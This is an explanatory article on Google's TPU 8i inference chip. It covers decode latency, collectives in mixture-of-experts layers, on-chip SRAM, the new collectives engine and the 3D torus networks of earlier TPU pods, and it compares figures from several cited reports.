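# Google's TPU 8i Inference Chip and the Boardfly Network

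## What TPU 8i is for and how a model runs across many chips

TPU 8i is a chip Google designed for running AI models after they have been trained, which engineers call inference or serving. TPU stands for Tensor Processing Unit, Google's name for its neural-network chips. Google uses TPUs for its Gemini models and rents them out through Google Cloud. It announced TPU 8i on 22 April 2026 together with TPU 8t, a chip mainly for training. The two differ in memory, some of their circuitry and how they connect to other chips of the same type. TPU 8t keeps the 3D torus, the grid-like network of earlier generations, while TPU 8i uses a new network called Boardfly, which can join up to 1,152 chips.

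The first TPU, which Google revealed in 2016, did only inference, and its 2017 successor was a training machine. Google has roughly alternated between the two kinds since then, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, wrote that the eighth generation "for the first time includes two distinct chips", but other sources describe pairs in earlier generations. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, mention a "TPU v4 lite" for inference alongside the v4 that trained models, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fifth generation made up of a cheaper v5e and a faster v5p. The inference and training labels are also rather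 loose. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) introduced the seventh-generation chip, Ironwood, as the first TPU "designed specifically for inference", but a year later Jouppi and colleagues, who work at Google, counted it among the company's training supercomputers.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) supports a better case for novelty. Three months before the announcement, the two Google engineers wrote that nobody had yet designed a TPU or a GPU (the graphics-derived chip that Nvidia and others sell for the same work) solely for large language model inference. For inference, the industry sold training systems with fewer chips or a smaller chip. TPU 8i departs from that practice at least in having more memory than its training counterpart, but it is not only for inference. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat) says that both chips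 can run various workloads, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) also assigns post-training to TPU 8i. In post-training, developers refine a model after its main training, and much of this work consists of having the model generate text. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added two more systems to the same generation in November 2026.

### One request, from prompt to answer

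When a user types a question into a chatbot, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Modular's *how does llm inference work* explains that in a typical layer, self-attention mixes information across the tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token on its own. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses the scores to choose the next token of the answer.

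This happens in two phases. During the first, prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once, because the whole prompt is already available. Prefill largely determines how long the user waits for the first token. During the second, decode, the chips generate the answer one token per step. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next step, so step 51 cannot start until step 50 has ended, no matter how many chips are available.

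Self-attention needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The chips store these vectors in the KV cache instead of recalculating them at each step. Prefill adds the entries for the prompt, and each decode step adds an entry for one more token. The cache therefore grows in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer, so a long conversation takes up a lot of memory.

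The two phases also have different bottlenecks. During prefill, a chip fetches a block of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens, so the limit is usually arithmetic. During decode, the same fetch serves only one token per request, so the limit is how fast the memory delivers data. Operators reduce this problem by batching, which means decoding for many users in the same step so that they share each fetch. According to Ma and Patterson, prefill and decode often run on different servers. They also say that prefill resembles training and that existing chips are a poor fit for decode.

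### Why one chip is not enough

Before large language models, inference in a data centre usually fitted on one chip, but a large language model can need more memory than one chip has. A worked problem in *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google engineers, uses a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each. The weights alone fill 400 gigabytes, while a single TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of main memory, some of which must go to the KV cache.

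Splitting a model across chips also makes each decode step faster, because the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time. The textbook spreads this model over 32 chips of the older TPU v4 type, so each holds 12.5 gigabytes. Every decode step has to read all the weights once. At about 1.2 terabytes per second, each chip needs around 10 milliseconds to read its share, so no step can be faster than that. A single chip with the same memory speed, if it could hold the whole model, would take about a third of a second. Operators therefore sometimes use more chips than they need to hold the model.

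*Parallelism Strategies and Communication Collectives* distinguishes four ways of dividing the work. Pipeline parallelism puts the first layers on one chip, the next layers on another, and so on. This solves the capacity problem but does little to speed up a single answer, since each token still goes through the layers in order. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer so that all the chips work on the same layer together. Expert parallelism applies to models whose feed-forward networks come in many alternative versions, called experts, and places different experts on different chips. Data parallelism sends different requests to different chips, each with its own copy of the relevant weights. Real systems combine these methods, commonly using data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the experts.

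Apart from data parallelism with complete copies, all of these require the chips to exchange data in the middle of a step.

### Three exchanges among four chips

A collective is an exchange in which a whole set of chips takes part. Three collectives matter most here, and four chips are enough to explain each.

Tensor parallelism often leads to an all-reduce. One number in a layer's output is the sum of thousands of products of weights and inputs. If four chips each hold a quarter of those weights, each can compute only a partial sum. Say the partial sums are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The all-reduce adds them and leaves the total, 10, on every chip.

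If the engineers cut the matrix the other way, each chip computes a complete quarter of the output vector, so the chips don't need to add their results. The next operation may still need the full vector on every chip, in which case an all-gather collects the four pieces (P, Q, R and S in the table below) and gives every chip a copy of all four.

In an all-to-all, each chip starts with a different piece of data for every chip in the set. Chip 0 keeps A0 and sends A1 to chip 1, A2 to chip 2 and A3 to chip 3. The other chips do the same with their own pieces.

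| | Chip 0 | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| All-reduce, after | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All-gather, before | P | Q | R | S |
| All-gather, after | P Q R S | P Q R S | P Q R S | P Q R S |
| All-to-all, before | A0 A1 A2 A3 | B0 B1 B2 B3 | C0 C1 C2 C3 | D0 D1 D2 D3 |
| All-to-all, after | A0 B0 C0 D0 | A1 B1 C1 D1 | A2 B2 C2 D2 | A3 B3 C3 D3 |

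An all-to-all moves data between chips without copying it, which reduces the time it takes. According to *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* in *How To Scale Your Model*, for large arrays on a ring of chips with traffic in both directions, an all-to-all takes a quarter as long as an all-gather, while an all-reduce takes twice as long as an all-gather. Chips can carry out an all-reduce or an all-gather by repeatedly passing data to their neighbours, because every chip uses the data that passes through it. In an all-to-all, only one chip needs each piece of data, and that chip may be far away.

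### One token in a mixture-of-experts layer

The all-to-all is important because of the mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small router selects a few experts for each token, so developers can make a model much larger without a matching rise in the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Ma and Patterson give as an example, has 256 experts per layer. All the experts must be held in memory, though, which increases the number of chips needed.

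*INC-MoE* (2026) works with a smaller case of 64 experts on four devices, of which each token uses eight. Chip 0 then holds experts 0 to 15, chip 1 holds 16 to 31, chip 2 holds 32 to 47 and chip 3 the rest. Imagine a token whose vector *x* is on chip 0 when it reaches this layer. The router's choice falls on experts 3, 9, 18, 22, 30, 41, 50 and 57, each with a weight *g* that sets how much it contributes. The layer has to compute

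*y* = *g*₃E₃(*x*) + *g*₉E₉(*x*) + *g*₁₈E₁₈(*x*) + … + *g*₅₇E₅₇(*x*),

where E₃(*x*) is the output of expert 3 for this token, and so on.

*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) divides the work into three steps. In the first, dispatch, chip 0 sends *x* to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Six of the eight chosen experts are on other chips, including three on chip 1. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) reports that existing systems send one copy per device, which the experts there share. Chip 1 therefore receives one copy of *x* instead of three, and chip 0 sends three copies in total, one to each of the other chips that hold chosen experts.

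In the second step, each chip runs its own experts on the tokens it has received. Chip 1 computes the outputs of experts 18, 22 and 30, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. It can do this without the other terms because *y* is a sum.

In the last step, called combine, chips 1, 2 and 3 each return one vector to chip 0, which adds them to the result from its own experts 3 and 9. The sum is the token's *y*, and the token can go on to the next layer.

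The other chips dispatch their own tokens at the same time. Any chip may need to send data to any other, and the amounts change from step to step with the router's choices, so dispatch and combine are both all-to-all exchanges with uneven message sizes. Both happen in every MoE layer, so a model with 60 such layers would need 120 exchanges, one after another, for each token it produces.

With only four chips, an all-to-all has little advantage over an all-gather, which sends every token to every chip. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a given chip has an 8.5 percent chance of holding none of a token's eight experts, so each token must be sent to an average of 2.74 of the three other chips. *INC-MoE* concludes that an all-gather would move only about 9 percent more data. The all-to-all's advantage grows when the experts are spread over more chips. With the same 64 experts on 16 chips, four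 to a chip, the same calculation gives an average of 6.3 of the 15 other chips, so an all-gather would move well over twice as much data as necessary.

### Links, hops, pods and slices

A link is a direct connection between two chips, over a copper wire or an optical fibre. Google calls the links between TPUs the inter-chip interconnect, or ICI. Data on these links doesn't pass through the host computers that feed the TPUs with work, and no separate switch chips direct the traffic. According to Jouppi and colleagues, each TPU in the torus machines has its own router, a circuit that forwards data meant for other chips (unrelated to the router in an MoE layer).

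A chip has only a handful of links, so in a large machine most pairs of chips have no direct connection. Data between them travels through other chips, and each passage over one link is called a hop. The wiring determines how many hops the all-to-all above takes. In a one-way ring of the four chips, piece A1 reaches chip 1 in one hop, A2 needs two hops and A3 needs three, so chip 0's data takes six hops in total. If the ring carries traffic both ways, A3 can go backwards in one hop and the total falls to four. If every pair of chips had its own link, the total would be three.

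A pod is the largest set of TPUs connected by ICI. Most jobs do not need a whole pod, and the part that one job receives is called a slice. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* defines a slice as a collection of chips inside the same pod, connected by ICI. A job can also use several slices, but data between them must travel over the ordinary data-centre network, which is much slower. In practice, this limits a model whose chips exchange data in every layer to a single pod.

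### Latency and bandwidth

Network speed has two measures. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, and bandwidth is the amount of data per second that can follow once it is flowing. More bandwidth does not by itself reduce latency, just as widening a long garden hose does not make the first water come out sooner after someone opens the tap.

How To Scale Your Model gives a latency of about one microsecond per hop for TPU v5e, and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second in each direction of a link. Suppose a message crosses six hops, and each chip on the way forwards the data as it arrives. One token's vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers makes a message of about 16 kilobytes, which takes a third of a microsecond to leave the sender and six microseconds to travel. An array about a thousand times larger also takes six microseconds to travel, but 336 microseconds to leave the sender.

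| | 16-kilobyte message | 16.8-megabyte message |
|---|---|---|
| Six hops, 50 GB/s | 6.3 µs | 342 µs |
| Six hops, 100 GB/s | 6.2 µs | 174 µs |
| Three hops, 50 GB/s | 3.3 µs | 339 µs |

Doubling the bandwidth nearly halves the time for the large array but does almost nothing for the small message. Halving the number of hops nearly halves the time for the small message and barely changes it for the large array. The boundary between the two cases is the size at which sending the data takes as long as one hop. How To Scale Your Model puts this size at about 45 kilobytes for this chip, using a slightly lower link speed.

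These are idealised figures for an older TPU, and they leave out delays from software and the chips themselves. In one of the textbook's examples, a small all-gather over three hops should take about three microseconds but takes closer to eight in practice. The table also leaves out congestion, because its figures are for a message that has the links to itself.

### What reasoning models and agents add

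A reasoning model generates a long series of intermediate tokens, its "thoughts", before it starts on the answer. The hardware decodes these tokens in the same way as the answer. At 10 milliseconds per step, as in the 200-billion-weight example, a 300-token answer takes three seconds. If 5,000 thought tokens come first, the user waits 50 seconds before the first visible word. Each thought token also adds an entry to the KV cache, so the request occupies more memory, and for longer.

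Agents lengthen the chain in another way. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In the pattern Vahdat and Lohmeyer describe, a primary agent breaks a goal into tasks and hands them to specialised agents. One user request can thus become dozens of model calls, many of which cannot begin until an earlier one has finished.

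Not every call adds to the wait, though, because some run at the same time. Suppose a planning agent writes 1,000 tokens, three coding agents then write 2,000 tokens each in parallel, and a checking agent writes the last 1,000. The chips generate 8,000 tokens in total, but the longest chain of dependent steps is 4,000 tokens. At 10 milliseconds per token, that chain takes 40 seconds, not counting each call's prefill or the time spent running the code. Vahdat writes that interactions between agents "magnify even small inefficiencies", and in this example an extra millisecond per token would make the user wait four seconds longer.

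## Inside the chip: compute, memory and the engine for collectives

Part of the delay in every decode step comes from moving data between memory, arithmetic units and network ports inside the chips. TPU 8i consists of several pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, in one package. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes two compute dies, an I/O die that handles traffic to and from the package, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the chip's main memory. Two more chiplets in the upper corners may be there only to stabilise the package.

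### The compute dies and their hosts

Each compute die has one TensorCore, which does most of the model's arithmetic. *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (2026) describes the TensorCore of Ironwood, the previous generation, as having a matrix unit, a vector unit and a small control unit. The matrix unit is a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next in lockstep, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it in many multiplications. The vector unit does the remaining work, such as normalising a token's vector between layers.

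The on-chip SRAM, which Google calls vector memory or VMEM, sits between the HBM and the matrix unit and is much smaller and faster than the HBM. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, data moves from HBM into the SRAM, through the matrix unit, back to the SRAM and out again. On a TPU, the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, determines in advance what to keep in the SRAM, whereas in an ordinary processor the hardware controls what stays in fast memory as the program runs.

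TPU 8i has two TensorCores, which can overlap communication and token selection with arithmetic better than one large core can. This helps during decode, when a chip spends much of its time on those two phases. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes the same arrangement in the previous chip, with two chiplets that each have one TensorCore and half of the HBM, although StorageReview presents the two cores as a major departure. TPU 8t departs from this layout because it has a single TensorCore.

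The host computers that feed the TPUs split text into tokens, group requests into batches and start the work. Earlier TPUs had hosts with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make, while the hosts for both eighth-generation chips use Axion, Google's own Arm-based processor. One host served four Ironwood chips. ServeTheHome reports one Axion for every two TPU 8i chips, which matches Vahdat's statement that Google doubled the number of hosts per server. StorageReview explains that the hosts' work grows with the number of simultaneous requests, so a slow host could leave the TPUs idle when many agents are running.

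Reports differ on TPU 8i's manufacturing process and on who is designing it. According to heise online, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 2-nanometre process, while Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* names TSMC's N3 family, which is a generation older. Tom's Hardware also understands that the Taiwanese company MediaTek is designing TPU 8i. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) credits Google with the compute die and MediaTek with the I/O die of a chip called Zebrafish. StorageReview uses that name for TPU 8i, but Counterpoint uses it for TPU 8t.

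### Three chips compared

Ironwood's SRAM size in the table is from StorageReview, and the network speed of the two new chips is from xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. The other figures are from Gupta and Mugazambi for the new chips and from Google Cloud for Ironwood. A petaflop here means a million billion arithmetic operations per second. FP4 and FP8 are four-bit and eight-bit number formats. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits, but they are less precise.

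| | TPU 8i | TPU 8t | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute | 10.1 petaflops (FP4) | 12.6 petaflops (FP4) | 4.6 petaflops (FP8) |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 216 GB | 192 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8,601 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 7,380 GB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 384 MB | 128 MB | 128 MB |
| ICI bandwidth, both directions together | 2,400 GB/s | 2,400 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| HBM bandwidth per petaflop | 852 GB/s (FP4) | 518 GB/s (FP4) | 1,599 GB/s (FP8) |

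Google gives the new chips' ICI bandwidth as 19.2 terabits per second, which is the 2,400 gigabytes per second in the table. This is the total across all of a chip's links, so no two chips can exchange data at that speed.

Sources also disagree about the number of HBM stacks on TPU 8t. ServeTheHome and StorageReview count six, while heise online counts four. Six is more plausible because each stack would then hold 36 gigabytes, as on TPU 8i.

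TPU 8i has three times the SRAM of Ironwood, twice the ICI bandwidth and 1.5 times the HBM capacity, but only 17 percent more HBM bandwidth, which usually limits decode. If each decode step reads 20 gigabytes of weights, it takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on Ironwood and at least 2.3 on TPU 8i. Storing the weights in FP4 instead of FP8 would halve both minimums. Ironwood has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, but according to xpu.pub it can run FP4 operations at its FP8 speed, so it also benefits from the reduced memory traffic. A much larger improvement in decode speed would therefore have to come from something other than HBM bandwidth, such as the SRAM, faster communication or better use of the extra HBM capacity.

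If operators fill the extra capacity with data that every step needs, each step takes longer. A TPU 8i takes 33 milliseconds to read all its HBM once, compared with 26 for Ironwood. The chip can serve more requests at once, or longer ones, but each user's tokens then arrive more slowly.

### Memory bandwidth for each unit of compute

TPU 8i has a fifth less peak compute than TPU 8t, its training counterpart, and a third more HBM bandwidth. That gives it 852 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each petaflop of peak compute, 64 percent more than TPU 8t's 518. At the Hot Chips conference, the Google presenter showed unlabeled pictures of the two chips and asked the audience which was which. The inference chip was the larger one, with more memory stacks. Ma and Patterson had argued that inference hardware needs better memory and communication more than it needs arithmetic.

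The ratio determines how many tokens a chip must process together to keep its matrix units busy. TPU 8i can do about 1,170 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. One byte holds two FP4 weights, and each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so each token needs four operations per byte. The matrix units run at full speed only if about 290 tokens share every weight the chip reads. On TPU 8t, the number is about 480. TPU 8i therefore wastes less of its arithmetic capacity on small batches, which operators need if they want short steps.

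Even 290 is high for a mixture of experts, because only the tokens routed to an expert share its weights. With 64 experts and eight used per token, each expert receives one token in eight on average, so a step would need about 2,350 tokens for each expert to reach that number. In practice, much of the chip's arithmetic capacity will probably sit idle during decode.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has about half as much memory bandwidth per unit of compute as TPU 8i, but a single Rubin can read a model's weights more than twice as fast. Rubin has 22,000 gigabytes per second of HBM bandwidth and 50 petaflops of FP4 compute for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, which works out to 440 gigabytes per second per petaflop. It uses HBM4, a newer kind of memory, while Google stayed with HBM3e for both of its chips.

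### The 11.6-exaflop pod

Google's headline figure for a TPU 8i pod is 11.6 exaflops (11,600 petaflops), against 1.2 for Ironwood. Most of this nearly tenfold increase comes from the number of chips. The TPU 8i pod has 1,152, which Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* compares with 256 for Ironwood. That count is consistent with the 1.2 exaflops, since 256 chips at 4.614 petaflops each give 1.18 exaflops. The larger pod accounts for a factor of 4.5, and higher compute per chip accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2.

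Ironwood also comes in a far larger pod. Google Cloud offers it with 256 or 9,216 chips, and the larger version reaches 42.5 exaflops, more than three times the figure for a TPU 8i pod. Customers can also rent a slice of 1,024 Ironwood chips, which has 4.7 exaflops, compared with 10.3 for the same number of TPU 8i chips.

The two figures may not refer to the same number format. Ironwood's 1.2 exaflops are FP8. Both heise online and xpu.pub report that the 11.6 exaflops are also FP8, but 1,152 chips at 10.1 petaflops, the FP4 rate, give 11.6 exaflops. Either TPU 8i is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, or the headline comparison is between FP4 on the new chip and FP8 on the old one. The second explanation seems more likely, because Gupta and Mugazambi write that native FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix unit in TPU 8t. If the same is true of TPU 8i, its FP8 rate is about 5 petaflops, only 9 percent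 above Ironwood's. Google's specifications do not list a separate FP8 rate for TPU 8i, so they cannot confirm this.

| Comparison | TPU 8i | Ironwood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline pods, 1,152 and 256 chips | 11.6 exaflops | 1.2 exaflops | 9.9 |
| Largest pods, 1,152 and 9,216 chips | 11.6 exaflops | 42.5 exaflops | 0.27 |
| 1,024 chips of each | 10.3 exaflops | 4.7 exaflops | 2.2 |
| One chip, if TPU 8i's FP8 rate equals its FP4 rate | 10.1 petaflops | 4.6 petaflops | 2.2 |
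| One chip, if TPU 8i's FP8 rate is half its FP4 rate | 5.05 petaflops | 4.6 petaflops | 1.1 |

For a model in FP4, the per-chip gain is 2.2 times either way, because Ironwood runs FP4 no faster than FP8. For a model in FP8, the gain is between 1.1 and 2.2 times. But models served in FP4 on Nvidia's chips lose some quality compared with FP8, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a report from the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

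### What fits in 384 megabytes

Vahdat claims that the larger SRAM allows for "keeping a model's active working set entirely on-chip" and says Google sized it for the KV caches of reasoning models. Gupta and Mugazambi make the weaker claim that the chip can keep a larger KV cache on silicon. A public model allows a rough test of both claims.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. In each, it compresses a token's keys and values into 512 numbers and stores another 64 that carry information about the token's position. This makes 61 × 576 = 35,136 numbers per token, or about 35 kilobytes at one byte each. If the SRAM held nothing else, its 384 megabytes would be enough for about 11,000 tokens.

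That is enough for one long answer. A request with 5,000 thought tokens takes up 176 megabytes, so two such requests nearly fill the on-chip memory. If 64 users share it, each gets room for about 170 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text. DeepSeek-V3's cache is unusually compact. Meta's older Llama 3 70B lacks this kind of compression and needs about 164 kilobytes per token at the same precision, so only about 2,300 tokens would fit.

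The cache cannot use all the SRAM, because everything the matrix unit works on also passes through the SRAM. On Ironwood, the SRAM holds the blocks of data that the TensorCore is processing and its intermediate results, as *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* describes. According to Google Cloud, the available SRAM often limits the size of these blocks. Weights arriving from HBM also need space, as does the data of small collectives that run on the TensorCore.

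The weights are a bigger obstacle to Vahdat's claim than the cache is. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and although one token uses only a small part of them, a large batch uses nearly all the experts. At one byte per weight, 64 chips would each have to hold about 10.5 gigabytes, 27 times their SRAM. Even 1,024 chips would each have to hold 655 megabytes. In FP4, that share would shrink to 328 megabytes and fit, with little room for anything else. For a model of this size, the active working set can therefore stay on the chip only if "active working set" excludes most of the weights. Smaller models spread over many chips could come closer to fitting.

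Together, 1,024 chips have 384 gigabytes of SRAM, which StorageReview considers enough to hold substantial KV caches without using HBM. But each chip has only 384 megabytes of its own and has to go through the network to use another chip's SRAM.

Keeping data in SRAM also saves less time than its speed suggests. StorageReview puts SRAM bandwidth at roughly ten times that of HBM, but TPU 8i can read 384 megabytes from HBM in 45 microseconds. If a decode step needs each piece of that data once, keeping all of it on the chip shortens the step by at most 45 microseconds, less than half a percent of a 10-millisecond step. Over the 4,000 dependent tokens in the earlier multi-agent example, this would save less than 0.2 seconds out of 40. The saving matters more if the steps are much shorter, or if the chip would otherwise have to fetch the same data several times in a step.

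### A simulation of the larger SRAM

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found such a case of repeated fetching. Their paper, *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026), describes a system of AI agents that helps TPU architects study chips in simulation, often before the chips exist. The architects' simulators try many combinations of chip, model, batch size and ways of dividing the model, producing hundreds of gigabytes of results. Coco puts these results into a database. When an architect asks a question, Coco's agents answer it by writing database queries, so a human can check where each number came from. Other agents then review the analysis.

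In a case study, the researchers used Coco to compare Ironwood with TPU 8i and explain how the additional SRAM and compute changed the way models ran. In Coco's analysis, increasing SRAM from 128 to 384 megabytes helped MoE models with fewer than 64 experts when the latency limit was under two seconds, but the benefit disappeared with more experts or a looser limit.

The cases that benefited did so because the larger SRAM allowed a batch size at which the expert weights just fitted on the chip. The chip could load the weights ahead of time and keep them there while using them, so the computation no longer had to wait for repeated fetches from HBM.

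Suppose the weights of a chip's experts in one layer take up 150 megabytes. They do not fit in 128 megabytes of SRAM, and if the tokens' intermediate results also need a lot of space, the chip may have to process the batch in three parts and fetch the weights again for each. At TPU 8i's HBM speed, one fetch takes 17 microseconds and three take 52. With 384 megabytes of SRAM, the chip can keep the weights in place for the whole batch and still have room to start loading the next layer's weights. Across 60 layers, fetching the weights once instead of three times would save about 2 milliseconds per step.

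This result comes from simulation, and Kushnir and colleagues do not report the size of the benefit. They also acknowledge that apparent differences between systems sometimes come from the simulator's assumptions. Still, the finding is fairly narrow, and the group has little reason to understate the value of Google's chip. Many large open models fall outside the favourable range. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, and Qwen3.5-397B, the Chinese model that Ibarra and colleagues ran on Ironwood, has 512. The benefit also came from expert weights, whereas Google justified the SRAM in its announcement by citing the KV cache. TPU 8i Max, which puts two TPU 8i chips on one package, doubles the SRAM again.

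### How Ironwood handles collectives

TPU 8i has a new unit for collectives, the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE), which replaces the four SparseCores in Ironwood. Google originally developed SparseCores for recommendation models. To rank videos, for example, such a model looks up many small entries scattered across enormous tables, and a matrix unit is bad at this. SparseCores also turned out to be useful for moving data between chips.

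Ibarra and colleagues describe how this works for a reduce-scatter, the first half of an all-reduce. In a reduce-scatter, the chips add up their partial sums, and each chip keeps the total for its own share of the data. The two halves of each Ironwood chip first combine their contributions over the fast link between them. The chips then exchange the results over ICI. The SparseCores manage this while the TensorCores continue with other work, and can send one block of data while adding up the next. In tests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, this raised throughput by 4 to 14 percent.

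Small collectives are harder to speed up this way because handing work to a SparseCore also takes time. For Qwen3.5, Google's software now keeps all-reduces and all-gathers below a certain size on the TensorCore. This improved throughput by 2.7 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 5.7 percent with 128.

Another of Google's changes shows roughly how much time a small collective can take. Before running the experts in a layer, the software had used separate all-gathers for two small arrays, one with the indices of the chosen experts and one with their weights. Merging the two all-gathers saved about 80 microseconds per layer in tests with DeepSeek-V3, or 4.6 milliseconds per step across the model's 58 layers with experts. If a hop on Ironwood takes about a microsecond, as on the older TPU v5e, travel between chips can explain only a small part of the saving per layer. The rest would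 be overhead in the chips and the software.

### What the CAE changes

TPU 8i has one CAE, on the I/O die next to the network circuits. According to ServeTheHome, it is there so that the chip no longer has to move data from other chips to a compute die before adding it up, or write the data to HBM and read it back.

The all-reduce with the partial sums 1, 2, 3 and 4 shows where these detours would occur. Assume that the chips pass a running total from one to the next:

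1. On each chip, the two TensorCores send their results to the I/O die, where the CAE adds them. On chip 2, for instance, the cores may hold 1 and 2, which gives the chip's partial sum of 3.
2. Chip 0 sends its 1 to chip 1. The CAE there adds 2 as the data arrives and sends 3 on to chip 2.
3. The CAE on chip 2 adds 3 and sends 6 to chip 3, where the last addition gives 10.
4. The total travels back to the other chips, and each I/O die passes it to its TensorCores.

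Without the CAE, data would have to travel from the I/O die to a compute die and back for each of the three additions between chips, possibly with a stop in HBM. Each addition has to wait for the one before it, so these delays accumulate. The real chips may use a different order, but any method of summing across chips has to combine arriving data with local data several times.

The CAE's usefulness depends on the type of collective. Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as a unit for reductions, in which chips add up results, and for synchronisation, in which they wait for one another. An all-reduce in tensor parallelism and the combine step of an MoE layer both fit this description well, but the layer's dispatch step involves no addition.

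Removing the SparseCores, which TPU 8t keeps, also has a drawback. StorageReview points out that they help with expert routing because they can sort tokens by expert and rearrange them before and after the exchange. On TPU 8i, another part of the chip has to do this, presumably the vector units of the TensorCores.

Google claims that the CAE reduces the on-chip latency of collectives by up to a factor of five. A collective also includes the time data spends on the links between chips, so the whole collective speeds up by less. If a collective takes 10 microseconds, 4 on the chips and 6 on the network, a fivefold cut reduces the on-chip time to 0.8 microseconds and the total to 6.8, which makes the collective about 1.5 times as fast. If the chips account for 8 of the 10 microseconds, the total falls to 3.6 and the collective is about 2.8 times as fast. Google has not published the actual proportions,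 and xpu.pub noted after the announcement that the company had given no figure for the CAE's effect on overall performance.

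## The 3D torus and how distance is counted in it

The time a collective spends on the links between chips depends on how the chips connect. Google connected them as a torus from TPU v2 until TPU 8i.

### From a line to a torus

In a line of eight chips, each linked to the next, data needs seven hops to get from the first chip to the last. A link from the last chip back to the first turns the line into a ring. Data can then travel in either direction, so no two chips are more than four hops apart.

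Eight such rings, arranged as the rows of a grid, form a two-dimensional (2D) torus if the chips in each column are also linked into a ring. Each chip then has four links. For a 3D torus, engineers stack several of these grids and link each chip to the ones directly above and below it, with wraparound links from the top grid to the bottom one. Each chip now has six links and belongs to three rings, one in each dimension. A torus has no edges or corners, so the network looks the same from every chip.

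A chip needs six links whether the torus has 64 chips or 9,600. How To Scale Your Model gives this as a reason TPUs are cheaper to wire together than GPUs and can form larger networks. The distances between chips grow with the network, though.

### From 256 chips to 9,600

A TPU v2 pod had 256 chips in a 16 × 16 torus, and a TPU v3 pod had 1,024 in a 32 × 32 torus, according to *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024). For TPU v4, Google wanted to quadruple the number again, to 4,096. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with a 2D torus of that size. Some wraparound links in TPU v3 were already too long for copper, and optical links cost more than ten times as much. The engineers were also concerned about bisection bandwidth, the combined capacity of the links that cross a cut through the middle of the machine. Only 128 links would cross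 the middle of a 64 × 64 torus, compared with 512 in a 16 × 16 × 16 torus with the same number of chips.

Google chose the 3D version and kept it for its later large pods: TPU v5p with 8,960 chips, Ironwood with 9,216 and TPU 8t with 9,600. The cheaper v5e and v6e went back to a 16 × 16 torus.

### Maximum and mean distance

The network diameter is the number of hops between the two chips that are farthest apart, by the shortest route. In a ring of *k* chips, the farthest chip is *k*/2 hops away, rounded down if *k* is odd. In a torus, data has to cover the distance in each dimension separately, and one chip is farthest away in all three at once. The diameter of a torus with sides *a*, *b* and *c* is therefore

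*D* = ⌊*a*/2⌋ + ⌊*b*/2⌋ + ⌊*c*/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Gupta and Mugazambi apply this to 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16 and get 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, which they compare with seven for Boardfly. For the largest pods the formula gives 24 hops on TPU v4 and 32 on v5p. Krause (2026), in *Shiftfly*, estimates about 32 for Ironwood and 33 for TPU 8t from their chip counts.

Packets on a healthy plain torus take these shortest routes. Zu and colleagues explain that a packet on TPU v4 finishes travelling along one dimension before starting the next, and goes the shorter way round each ring.

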